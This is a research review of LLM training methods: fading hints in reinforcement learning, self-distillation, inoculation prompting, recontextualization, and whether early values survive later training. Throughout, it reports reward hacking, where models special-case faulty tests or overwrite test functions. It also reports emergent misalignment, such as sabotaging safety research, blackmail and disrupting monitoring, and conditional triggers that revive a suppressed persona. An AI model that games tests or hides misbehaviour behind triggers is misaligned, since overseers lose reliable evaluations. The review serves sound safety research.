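These methods aim for good performance without hints but withdraw the hints in different ways. Li and colleagues used a fixed schedule, showing the first half of each solution and later only the first quarter. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) starts without hints and adjusts them to the model's progress. After each pass through the questions, it reveals one more segment of a question's solution if all the model's unaided answers were wrong, and one fewer if any was right. With four answers per question, the hint tends to shrink once the model succeeds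 unaided about 16% of the time, because at least one of the four is then right more often than not.

The methods also differ in which prompt the model learns from. Li and colleagues reward answers the model gives when it sees the question and hint together, so training makes good answers more likely when the hint is there. Any improvement without the hint has to carry over through the shared weights. Phan and colleagues use the hint only to find a better answer than the model's unaided ones, then train the model to produce that answer from the question alone.

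### How much does a correct answer depend on the hint?

A hint can produce a mixed group just by doing the hard part for the model. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore measure hint reliance, which is how much more probable an answer is with the hint than without it. For an answer τ to question *q* with hint *h*, it is

ρ(τ) = log π(τ | q + h) − log π(τ | q),

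where π is the probability the model gives to the whole answer. The hint's overall reliance, ρ, is the average of this over the correct answers the model gives with the hint.

Let *p*ₕ be the chance of success with the hint and *p* the chance without it. With the hint, a correct answer's probability is *p*ₕ times its share among correct answers, Pₕ(τ | correct). Without the hint, it is *p* times P(τ | correct). Dividing one by the other and taking logarithms gives

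ρ(τ) = log(pₕ/p) + log[Pₕ(τ | correct)/P(τ | correct)].

Averaged over the correct hinted answers, the last term is a KL divergence, which is never negative. So ρ is at least log(*p*ₕ/*p*), and rearranging gives

p ≥ pₕ · exp(−ρ).

If the model succeeds half the time with a hint and ρ is 1, it must succeed at least 18% of the time without the hint. If ρ is 5, the guaranteed minimum is only 0.3%.

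The success rate without the hint can be far above this minimum. Suppose that without a hint, a model solves a geometry question half the time with coordinates and 0.3% of the time with a theorem about circles. With a hint that points to the theorem, it solves the question half the time with the theorem and never with coordinates. Reliance is high, at log(0.5/0.003) or about 5.1, because the hint changed the method. The bound therefore guarantees only a 0.3% success rate without the hint, but the model still succeeds just over half the time.

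The bound compares the same model with and without the hint before any training on the hinted answers, so it does not prove that such training will help. Xia and colleagues argue that training is more likely to carry over to prompts without the hint when the hinted answers were already plausible without it, which is a reasonable but additional assumption.

The same inequality limits how useful a low-reliance hint can be. If the model solves a question 1% of the time and a hint raises this to 50%, ρ must be at least log 50, or about 3.9. A hint that raises it only to 12.5% can have a ρ as low as about 2.5. Penalising reliance therefore tends to favour weaker hints.

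### Training a second model to write hints

Xia and colleagues trained a second model, the hinter, to write hints for questions where all eight answers had failed. Given the question, one of the failed answers and a reference solution, the hinter writes four hints. Its reward for each valid hint is the chance of a mixed group multiplied by exp(−ρ/0.3), with ρ first divided by the answer's length in tokens.

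Dividing ρ by the answer's length weakens the penalty's connection with the bound. For a 1,000-token answer with a ρ of 5, the result is 0.005 and the multiplier is 0.98, so the hinter is barely penalized, even though the bound guarantees a success rate of only 0.3% without the hint. Whether the penalty helps therefore has to be tested in experiments.

The researchers tested two models on six sets of mathematics problems without hints, and averaged the accuracy.

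| Training | Llama, 3 billion parameters | Qwen, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 37.8% |
| GRPO without hints | 21.9% | 41.1% |
| Hinter without the reliance penalty | 23.7% | 42.7% |
| Hinter with the penalty | 24.6% | 44.2% |

Hints helped both models, and the penalty helped too, but by only 0.9 and 1.5 points. On Llama, all three penalty strengths tested worked better than none. Without the penalty, reliance on hints rose steadily during training. However, Xia and colleagues reported each model's best score during training and did not report how much scores varied across repeated runs. Each training step also took 2.6 to 3.8 times as long as a step of ordinary GRPO, so more training without hints might have closed part of the gap.

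The penalty also made the hints shorter. For a question about two moving lines, the penalised hinter used 18 words to suggest expressing their intersection in terms of a parameter and then eliminating it. The unpenalised hinter used 108 words to set up coordinates and equations. The model solved the question 13% of the time with the short hint and 38% with the long one.

But a hint with low reliance isn't always a good lesson. In another example, the penalised hinter produced a hint to expect a result "just above 25" for the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid. The diagonal is exactly 25, so the hint nearly gave the answer away.

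### Does fading the hints matter?

In their main experiment, Li and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on hard mathematics questions with hints, then tested it without hints on five sets of competition problems. It averaged 63.26%, compared with 60.44% for the same training without hints and 53.14% before training. After 1,100 steps, the hinted model had reached 61.05%, slightly more than the model trained without hints reached in 2,000.

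This gain depended on reducing the hints. The successful model saw half of each solution for 100 steps and a quarter for the remaining 1,900. A model that saw half throughout training scored 60.26%, no better than one trained without hints.

Reducing the hints from a quarter of the solution to none brought no further improvement, probably because a quarter of a solution helps so little that training with it was already close to training without hints. Without hints, the untrained model failed all eight attempts on 3,812 of about 26,000 questions. With a quarter of the solution, it failed all eight on 3,155, and with half, on 143.

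Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter*, withdrew hints more gradually. A stronger model split each solution into steps and rated their importance, and the hardest questions came with the three most important steps. Each time the model in training practised a question twice, the program removed the least important remaining step. The trained model averaged 62.6% on six sets of problems without hints, compared with 60.8% for a model that kept its hints throughout training.

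Fang and colleagues attribute the lower score to over-reliance on hints. But a model always trained with hints also gets less practice on questions without them, and could do worse for that reason alone. To measure dependence, we need to test the same model with and without hints.

After training, Yu and colleagues' model scored 70.1% without hints and 74.2% with selected hints, a gap of 4.1 points. The gap before training was 3.4 points. Training raised both scores by about ten points and made the model only slightly more dependent on hints, if at all. This comparison is rough because the researchers had selected hints by how much they helped the untrained model on the test questions themselves, which probably exaggerates the gap before training.

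Misleading hints did limited damage in the experiments by Fang and colleagues. A model trained with contradictory hints scored 50.6% on a 2024 competition, compared with 54.5% for one trained with good hints and 44.0% before training. Since the competition has only 30 questions, the 3.9-point difference amounts to little more than one question. The reward probably helped, because a model that follows a bad hint to a wrong answer gets no reward. The researchers did not continue training to see whether the difference would disappear.

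### When the hint gives away the answer

Hints can fail completely if they let the model skip the reasoning. Phan and colleagues showed this with a small simulated learner that could either work through a problem or pick one of 100 possible answers directly. When they trained it with the full solution always visible, including the final answer, it learned to use that answer. Once they removed the solution, its accuracy fell to 1%, the same as guessing.

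Each hard problem in this simulation contained four steps, and the learner initially got each step right only one time in sixteen. Ordinary GRPO almost never found a complete solution and stayed at 0.0%. The reference solutions were helpful but always wrong about three of the eight kinds of hard step. When the learner both copied these solutions and practised unaided, it reached only 12.8%.

With the adaptive method, the learner reached 99.5%, because it learned from a hinted answer only when that answer was correct and all its unaided answers had failed. On average, just over seven such answers per run were enough, since the same kinds of step recurred across problems. The simulation was built to include a shortcut, so it can't be used to estimate how often real models take one. But Phan and colleagues also trained a real model with full hints and saw the same pattern. It quickly earned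 high rewards with answers only a few tokens long, then did poorly on new questions without hints.

Hints that withhold the answer can slow early progress. In *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* (2025), a model trained with general hints improved more slowly at first than one trained with GRPO alone. It sped up after about 100 steps and eventually overtook the other model. The paper suggests that the model first had to learn how to use the hints.

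### When a model with the solution teaches itself

In on-policy self-distillation, a model acts as its own teacher. The student copy receives only the question and writes an answer. The teacher copy also receives privileged information, such as a reference solution, which won't be available when people use the model. At each token of the student's answer, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This gives the student feedback on every token, whereas GRPO gives one reward for the whole answer.

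A teacher model that has seen the solution has little need to check its work, so it gives low probability to words such as "wait" and "perhaps". The student learns to avoid these words too, although it still needs to check its own work. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, cite several studies in which this made models worse at correcting their own mistakes. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) describes a related explanation, a form of the imitation gap in which the student learns an average of what the teacher would do with different solutions.

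Adhinarta and colleagues also found that some reported gains came from testing models on their training problems. An earlier coding experiment had used the same problems for training and testing, with only some of the checks on each program held back. When Adhinarta and colleagues kept the test problems separate, a self-distillation method called SDPO made all three models worse on average over four runs, while GRPO improved them.

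| Model | Change with SDPO | Change with GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −2.5 points | +3.7 points |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.5 points | +4.9 points |
| Olmo-3-7B | −9.9 points | +2.6 points |

The 14-billion-parameter model also wrote fewer distinct programs in eight attempts at the same training problem after SDPO than after GRPO. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on one science subject with SDPO lowered its average accuracy in other areas by 7 to 17 points, whereas GRPO slightly raised it.

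The privileged information may not cause every effect of this training. Adhinarta and colleagues tested another method on mathematics and found that showing the teacher the reference solution barely changed its probabilities. Most of that method's effect came from running the teacher, but not the student, in a mode that reasons at length.

The harm also varies with what the teacher sees. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, cites relative drops in accuracy of up to 17% in models that reason at length, and argues that the teacher's information is riskier the more it presupposes the solution. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that showing the teacher full solutions improved some models and harmed others.

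### Looking beyond accuracy

Studies of hints in reinforcement learning mostly measure accuracy after the hints are removed. Some also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is right, as a sign of variety. Li and colleagues found that training with hints raised pass@k at every *k* they tested, whereas ordinary training on easy questions lowered it at large *k*. This is evidence against a severe loss of variety, but pass@k doesn't measure which methods a model uses. A model that solves every question with coordinates can score as well as one that switches between five methods.

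In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026) examined a model's reasoning after the hints were gone. They had a larger model write solutions while a tutor model compared its progress with a reference. When the larger model got stuck, the tutor cut the failed part and inserted a hint phrased as the model's own thought. They then trained a smaller student model to reproduce the finished text through supervised fine-tuning.

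With no tutor present, the student model wrote its own hint-like passages in 30.5% of its proof attempts. Student models trained on text without hints wrote none. Just after these passages, the model's next-word predictions were uncertain about twice as often as before fine-tuning, while elsewhere they had become more certain.

The student also scored 64.4% on a mathematics competition, compared with 60.6% for one trained on the larger model's unedited text. Mahdavi and colleagues caution that the new habit may not have caused the improvement. The hints were part of the text the student learned to write, so hints in a prompt might not leave a similar habit. The researchers did not train the student further, so the habit might not last.

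To test for a lasting change in style, researchers could use geometry questions that a model can solve equally well with coordinates or with classical theorems. They would train one copy with hints towards coordinates, another with hints towards theorems, and a third without hints. They would then give all three copies new questions without hints and record which method each answer used. Finally, they would continue training without hints and repeat the test, using several seeds for each copy.

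GRPO might do little to remove such a preference. Suppose 90% of one copy's answers use coordinates, and both methods succeed 60% of the time. Coordinates then account for 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones, so on average the reward favours neither method. The test should therefore include questions on which coordinates usually fail, to see whether the copy changes its method when doing so would earn more reward.

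Researchers could test for preferences by asking each copy to choose between two correct solutions. They could also add wrong hints to some questions, as Soubki and colleagues did, and check whether the copies trained with hints follow the wrong hints more often than the copy trained without any.

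## Why does one training instruction fade while another is absorbed?

An instruction in a prompt can act at two points in training, when the model writes a response and when training changes the weights to make that response more likely. The prompt is normally the same at both points, but a developer can add, remove or replace the instruction between them. This choice strongly affects how the model later behaves without the instruction.

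Suppose a model has to write a program that returns the smallest of three numbers. The prompt includes a faulty test that expects 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. An honest program returns 0 and fails the test, while a cheating one passes by returning 20 for exactly those inputs. The training instruction is to pass the tests by any means, and we want to know how often the model will cheat later without that instruction.

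| Instruction present when the model responds? | Instruction present when the weights change? | Method | Later behaviour without the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Ordinary training | Cheats if the training responses cheated |
| Yes | No | Context distillation | Cheats more, as if still instructed |
| No | Yes | Inoculation prompting on existing responses | Usually cheats less than after ordinary training |
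| Yes | Yes | Inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning | Varies between experiments |

A fifth method, recontextualization, can use one instruction at the first point and a different one at the second.

### What the prompt leaves to be learned

A simple reading of the table is that the model learns whatever the prompt does not explain. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses the same calculation as for hint reliance to measure A, how much an instruction explains. Here, though, a high A can be useful.

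Let q(y | x) be the probability of a response *y* to a prompt *x* in the training data, and π₀(y | x) its probability under the model before training. Without the instruction, training has to close a gap of log q(y | x) − log π₀(y | x). The instruction reduces this gap by exactly A, the amount it adds to the response's log probability before training. If the model cheats 1% of the time without the instruction and 50% of the time with it, A is log 50, or about 3.9, for cheating as a whole. If half the programs in the training data cheat, a model that sees the instruction already cheats at that rate, while a model that doesn't see it has to become 50 times as likely to cheat.

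### When the instruction is dropped before the update

In context distillation, a model responds with an instruction in its prompt and then trains on those responses with the instruction removed, so it has the whole gap between its prompted and unprompted behavior to learn. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025) mention in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* that developers have used this method to improve reasoning and to make models helpful and honest by default. A model absorbs bad instructions in the same way. If it cheats half the time when told to, it would learn to cheat about half the time unprompted.

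Deleting the cheating responses before training can fail to solve the problem, as some of the same researchers had found in August 2025. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each came with one incorrect test, and told it to pass the tests even if that meant writing special cases. The model cheated 28% of the time. They sampled ten responses per problem and kept only honest ones. They then checked the results by hand and caught two or three cheating programs that an automated judge had missed. The final data set had just 146 responses.

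The model cheated more on new problems of the same kind when it was trained on these honest responses without the instruction, and less when the instruction was kept in the training prompts.

The responses contained the model's reasoning as well as its programs. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. In the smallest-of-three problem, which comes from this data set, the model noticed the faulty test, considered writing a special case for it, and then wrote the honest program.

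The account predicts the increase only if we apply it to the model's reasoning as well as its programs. The instruction doesn't make honest programs more likely, so training on those programs without it teaches the model nothing dishonest. But the instruction does make the model think about passing tests. When it is removed, nothing in the prompt accounts for those thoughts, so the model learns to have them unprompted, which can lead to cheating.

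The effect also depended on the model. GPT-4o cheated more after training on the same responses, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheated less. A plausible reason is that when a model's cheating rate is high, training on honest programs lowers it more than training on suspicious reasoning raises it. Every model still cheated more when trained without the instruction than with it. Subliminal learning between copies of one model therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it may have contributed in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest.

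Critics questioned whether the filtering removed the problems where cheating was most tempting. If it did, the remaining responses would mostly discuss cheating where there was little reason to cheat, and training on them would reward that discussion. The researchers replied that with ten responses per problem, they could often find an honest one even for tempting problems.

Another objection concerned the comparison group. The researchers reported that training on honest responses without the instruction led to nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on cheating responses. But the ordinary training kept the instruction, which should itself have limited what the model learned. A fairer comparison is with training on cheating responses without the instruction, which produced the most cheating.

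The most useful missing test would be to train on the programs alone, without the reasoning. If the reasoning is responsible, most of the increase should disappear. Another missing test is to train the model further on the task to see whether the increase lasts.

### When the instruction is added for the update

Inoculation prompting does the reverse. When training responses show an unwanted trait, a developer adds an instruction requesting that trait to the prompts, trains the model on them, and then uses the model without the instruction. In a version of the test-cheating experiment published by Anthropic, Wichers and colleagues trained a model on cheating programs, and it learned to cheat. When they added an instruction to cheat to every training prompt, the trained model wrote correct programs when prompted without that instruction.

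In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) showed that the method can separate two traits that always occur together in the training data. They rewrote the solutions to school mathematics problems in Spanish, all in capital letters. GPT-4.1 learned both habits from these solutions and carried them over to unrelated chat questions. When each training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered chat questions in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

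The method also worked when the traits appeared in different responses. Tan and colleagues trained a model on a set of answers, half in Spanish and half in French, and it later answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When they added the Spanish instruction only to the Spanish answers, the model reliably answered in French.

Developers care more about a side effect called emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models also began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice.

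Tan and colleagues produced the effect with three data sets: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and odd but harmless tastes in art and music. In each case, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced bad answers to general questions, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The instruction accounted for the apparent malice but did not mention insecure code.

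One proposed explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour everywhere. Several tests support this. During training with the Spanish instruction, the probability of capitalised English answers under a neutral prompt rose close to 1, while the probability of Spanish answers soon levelled off. In the insecure-code experiment, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code protected the model, but a similarly worded instruction that did not mention them failed to do so.

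The researchers also taught a small model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as a direct instruction about Spanish, but "You are Alice" worked less well, and they could not explain why.

On this account, an instruction will also fail if the model ignores it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions to give harmful advice often failed to produce any, perhaps because the model refused. It cites Wichers and colleagues' finding that instructions which produce more of a trait protect better against it. Asking the model to play a "villainous and wicked advisor" produced more misalignment.

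In a forum thread titled *Inoculation prompting*, a researcher from Wichers and colleagues' project argues that the method works because its instruction makes the model behave worse than the training data. If half the training programs cheat but the instructed model would cheat 90% of the time, training on them makes cheating less likely.

### Does the trait disappear or become tied to the prompt?

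An instruction can keep a trait from spreading to other contexts even if it doesn't explain the trait. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) found that an arbitrary fixed prompt can also do this. The model learns to show the trait when that prompt is present and shows it less elsewhere, an effect they call conditionalization.

A small calculation shows how the two effects can combine. Let the log-odds of cheating be *b* + *w*, where *b* is the model's general tendency to cheat and *w* is the extra effect of the training prompt. The prompt is present at every update, so training raises *b* and *w* by equal amounts. Without the prompt, the log-odds are just *b*. Suppose the model cheats 1% of the time without any instruction, and training continues until it cheats 99% of the time on the training prompts.

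| Instruction in the training prompts | Cheating on those prompts before training | Cheating without the instruction after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 99% |
| Unrelated to cheating | 1% | 50% |
| Weak request to cheat | 50% | 9% |
| Strong request to cheat | 90% | 3% |

The unrelated instruction doesn't explain the behavior, but it still absorbs half of the change that would otherwise go into the general tendency. A request to cheat gives more protection because less change is needed. A real network might not divide the change equally, which may explain why Tan and colleagues found no protection from an irrelevant instruction while Riché and Warncke found some.

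Conditionalization can also suppress useful traits. This may be why the Spanish instruction also weakened GPT-4.1's habit of writing in capitals. Riché and Warncke varied the wording of the instruction during training so that the model could not rely on one fixed text. This sometimes restored the wanted trait but often weakened the protection against the unwanted one.

In the calculation, restoring the instruction brings back both *b* and *w*, so the model cheats 99% of the time again. Tan and colleagues found that prompts could bring back inoculated traits quite easily. For example, telling the insecure-code model that it writes insecure code was enough to make it misaligned on other subjects.

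*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes triggers that would be much harder to anticipate. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction, then tested it with harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI." The model gave misaligned answers again, but the same prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

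Another experiment used a data set in which a small share of the answers fitted Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the trained model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the format of those answers. Ten models were inoculated with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." In nine of them, the persona almost never appeared without a system prompt, but it returned nearly every time the instruction was restored.

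The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back at substantial rates. The account does not predict this, since forbidding a trait should not make it more likely. The models may have tied the persona to features that both instructions share, such as particular words. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) supports a version of this idea, since prompts that revived a suppressed trait more strongly also put the model in internal states closer to those produced by the training instruction.

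With the inoculation instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so in up to 90% of answers. A different instruction suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts brought it back.

An inoculated model can therefore resemble the parcel robot that reads labels when alone and follows a guide when there is one. Tests without the instruction can't reveal the remaining bias. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes a method that adds clean examples to the training data. It also describes a proposed precaution, which is to include a password in the training instruction and block that password when the model is in use. But blocking the password would not stop harmless prompts from acting as triggers.

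### Changing the instruction between the two points

Inoculation prompting often starts with responses that already contain the unwanted trait. In recontextualization, the model writes new responses under an instruction to behave well, or under no instruction, and then trains on them under an instruction that permits or requests bad behaviour. In the running example, it might respond after being told to write a general solution, then train on that response as if it had been told to pass the tests by any means.

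Azarbal and colleagues tested this on tasks where users said how they would score the answer, for instance by counting keywords. GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 responses to each request, a program picked the highest-scoring one, and the model trained on the chosen responses. With unmodified prompts, this training taught the model to pursue high scores at the expense of quality. When the researchers changed the training prompts to encourage overfitting to the scoring criteria, the model did so less than it had before training.

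Using the same prompt at both points made the problem worse, whether that prompt was neutral, discouraged score-chasing or encouraged it. Selection can explain this result, which seems to contradict inoculation prompting. Suppose a model cheats in 1% of its responses, and a cheating response always scores highest. With 50 responses per task, about 40% of tasks will have at least one response that cheats, so the chosen responses cheat 40 times as often as the model does. Training on them under the same neutral prompt teaches the model to cheat more.

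Now suppose the training prompt encourages cheating and would make the model cheat half the time. The selected responses cheat only 40% of the time, so training reduces cheating. If the model is also given the encouraging prompt when it generates the responses, almost every selected response cheats, so training increases cheating. The effect depends on whether the selected responses cheat more often than the model normally would when given the training prompt.

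Irrelevant instructions did not help, as the account predicts. A general instruction to overfit worked better than one describing the specific trick for each task, so developers may not have to predict exactly how a model will cheat.

The code experiment resembled the running example. Each problem came with three tests, the first of which was wrong, and the reward was the number of tests passed. Recontextualization kept the model from learning to write special cases for the wrong test. Models cheated most when the researchers later asked them to, but recontextualization also improved most on ordinary training under that instruction. An inoculated model, by contrast, may show the trait more strongly when given its training instruction again.

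A drawback of this resistance is that a model trained on honest answers to requests for cheating also learns to disregard requests. Ordinary training improved GPT-4.1-mini's performance on a general test of following instructions, while recontextualization usually improved it less and sometimes made it slightly worse. The differences were small, and performance on a broad test of knowledge did not consistently decline. Azarbal and colleagues point out that developers sometimes need a model to misbehave on request, for example to find weaknesses in a coding environment.

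The 2026 conference version reports that recontextualization also prevented models from learning to overwrite the functions that evaluate them and from becoming sycophantic. It is uncertain how well the method works over long training runs, because swapping the instructions will no longer make a difference if the model comes to behave the same way under both.

### The same instruction at both points in reinforcement learning

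In reinforcement learning, the model usually generates responses and trains on them under the same prompt. An inoculation instruction in that prompt encourages the behaviour that the reward mistakenly favours, so the model may learn to cheat sooner. Researchers hope the model will cheat only when given the instruction, or at least that the cheating won't lead to broader misalignment.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested the second possibility in November 2025, using coding environments from the company's real training process. Models that learned to cheat in these environments also began to sabotage safety research and cooperate with malicious users. An instruction that presented cheating as acceptable didn't stop the cheating, but it reduced the broader misalignment by 75% to 90%, according to Dubiński and colleagues. Anthropic has since begun using the method to train its Claude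 models.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found a similar result in an open experiment that trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so nearly all the time, with or without an inoculation instruction. Those trained without the instruction also became more misaligned on tests that offered chances to blackmail someone or frame a colleague, while those trained with it scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

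Another replication, by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, did not find this benefit. An instruction asking the model to cheat produced the highest average misalignment, though they say the error bars are too wide to conclude much. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* notes that the models in this replication cheated consistently but became misaligned only in some runs. If there was little misalignment to begin with, the instruction could not have prevented much.

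Results conflict on whether inoculation stops the cheating itself. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models cheated in nearly every response while the prompt described a loophole, and almost never once it did not. But removing the instruction also removed the information about how to cheat, so the models may have behaved well because they didn't know of the loophole.

In a benchmark published in December 2025, researchers gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model a loophole that it had to discover. It could pass any problem by writing its own version of the function that ran the tests. Before training, it cheated in 0.09% of responses. After 200 steps of GRPO without safeguards, it cheated in about 79%, and in another 14% it solved the problem but also overwrote the tests.

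Inoculation gave uneven protection. Some runs cheated little after the instruction was removed, while others had almost completely learned to cheat. The instruction that protected best also described the loophole, and it reduced coding performance the most. The account predicts some benefit from a more specific instruction, but not such large differences between runs that used the same one. These results don't contradict Anthropic's, because the benchmark measured cheating, not broader misalignment.

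The same benchmark produced a milder version of the clean-data result. When the researchers excluded every successful cheat from the updates, cheating still rose slightly, to 0.9%, because attempts to overwrite the tests still spread through responses that also solved the problem. Penalising cheats instead of excluding them kept the rate close to zero.

### Why the model's own responses may be easier to explain

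Anthropic's successful instructions were quite general, while Wichers and colleagues needed specific ones for fixed training data. Mallen suggests in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that the difference comes from whether the model wrote the training responses itself. If the model cheats after reading a general instruction, that instruction already made this kind of cheating likely. A fixed data set may contain a kind of cheating that the model would never have chosen under the same instruction, so the instruction leaves much of it unexplained.

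This could also explain a failure in Anthropic's study. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the researchers took existing responses, changed the prompts to say that cheating was acceptable, and trained a model on the edited prompts and original responses. The model still became misaligned, especially on tasks where it acted as an agent. A response written without permission to cheat may include reasoning about breaking a rule, and adding permission to the prompt afterwards doesn't explain that reasoning.

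Dubiński and colleagues tested the idea with wrong answers to trivia questions. They trained GPT-4.1 with an inoculation instruction on either its own wrong answers or those of a Qwen model. When the instruction appeared again, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on Qwen's. Similar training clearly helped a DeepSeek model but did not help Qwen, so the source of the responses can't be the only factor.

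Including reasoning in the training responses also reduced misalignment. A DeepSeek model trained on another model's wrong answers was misaligned 18.4% of the time under the original instruction. The rate fell to 6.3% when the answers came from a model that had reasoned first but the reasoning was removed, and to 3.1% when the reasoning was included. Here the reasoning probably made it clear that the user wanted a wrong answer, whereas in the experiment with honest programs it was the source of the bad habit.

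### When a belief does not work like an instruction

If an instruction works by making cheating seem normal, teaching the model beforehand that cheating is normal should also help. Jose and Stastny tried this by training the model, before reinforcement learning, on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke well of cheating, defended that view in debates, and approved of its own cheating responses.

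It also learned to cheat faster, as we would expect if the documents had made cheating less surprising. But it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. On a combined score where higher is worse, its four runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, while the five cheating runs without documents or an inoculation instruction ranged from 0.25 to 0.36. Part of the difference was present before reinforcement learning, because the documents had made the model more willing to disrupt monitoring.

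This is the clearest evidence against the simplest form of the account. Making cheating more likely in advance did not prevent what the model learned from it. Jose and Stastny suggest that pretraining had already linked cheating with bad character, and that the documents did not break this link and may have strengthened it. An instruction can give the model another reason to cheat at each update, without having to remove the old association.

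They also tested whether documents could create a new link. A second set of about 19,000 documents described models that cheat as favouring ethical judgements based on consequences. Neither training on the documents alone nor learning to cheat without them produced a marked shift towards such judgements. When the model trained on the documents and then learned to cheat, it made such judgements much more often.

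## Do values learned early in a language model's training survive later stages?

Many early values survive later stages, at least over the training that researchers have followed. Training a model on Jose and Stastny's documents about cheating changed what it learned in the next stage. Any later stage could reinforce an early value, reverse it or leave it unchanged. Training on examples of the opposite opinion usually replaces an early opinion. Preference comparisons and reinforcement learning do so less reliably, and some early training has no visible effect until a later stage begins to change the model.

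### Stances that form during fine-tuning

Bhatia and colleagues tracked the stances of four Llama and Qwen models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, through SFT and then preference training. For SFT they used two public data sets that are usually used to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions. In WildChat, which contains real conversations with a chatbot, 72% of the responses they sampled on contested topics were neutral. In Alpaca, which a language model wrote, 67% of them supported the position in question.

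The models took on these leanings quickly. When the smallest Llama trained on WildChat, its share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points and was close to its peak after 9% of the training. When it trained on Alpaca, the neutral share hardly changed and the share of supportive answers rose by 15 points.

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models further on two standard sets of preference data, using DPO, PPO and SimPO. PPO uses reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty for diverging from the post-SFT model. SimPO resembles DPO but has no reference model. The researchers conclude that this stage changed stances little or not at all. That is fair for abortion, where no stance moved by more than 13 points, but on climate change, support rose by 20 points with PPO and 27 with SimPO.

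Most stances may have survived because the chosen and rejected responses in most pairs of the preference data took nearly the same stance and differed in length, tone or style. For example, a model can learn to prefer the better written of two neutral answers without becoming less neutral.

To test this, Bhatia and colleagues had a larger model write a supporting and an opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. They made two versions of the data, one with the supporting response always marked as chosen and the other with the opposing response. On immigration, DPO with the supporting responses chosen raised the smallest Llama's support by 53 points. This model rarely expressed opposition after SFT, and DPO with the opposing responses chosen moved it only partway towards opposition, which did not become its main stance.

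The same amount of pressure could produce both results. Adding 3 to the log-odds of a stance raises it from 40% to 93%, but from 2% to only 29%. A stance that is rare after SFT therefore needs much more pressure to become dominant.

SimPO raised support by only 15 points. Bhatia and colleagues say this is because it stops changing the model once the chosen response is more probable than the rejected one by a set margin. But changing the margin made little difference, so this explanation may be incomplete. PPO moved support by 2 points at most, even though the responses now clearly disagreed. The KL penalty is the likely reason, since reducing its weight allowed larger changes.

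Evidence from much larger models also points to the importance of SFT. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which went through further training after SFT, with versions that received only SFT after pretraining. The two versions scored similarly on tests of unsafe answers, needless refusals and cheating. The researchers caution that other model families may differ. The comparison also can't separate the effect of SFT from that of pretraining, or show what later stages could have changed if their data had opposed these traits.

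### Why balanced data may not restore balance

Liu and colleagues tried to undo models' opinions. They built 11 sets of training data from their survey questions, raising the share of answers typical of one group, such as Democrats, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They then trained three base models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, in five ways: SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO or GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order.

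Training usually exaggerated an imbalance in the data. On reworded versions of questions from the training data, models that had been through only SFT leaned towards the majority 13 to 17 points more than the data did, averaged over the uneven mixtures. Part of this exaggeration comes from counting only each model's most probable answer, so that a model that gives the Democratic answer a 70% probability on every question counts as completely Democratic. A measure based on the full probabilities still showed some exaggeration, but less. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers roughly matched the mixture.

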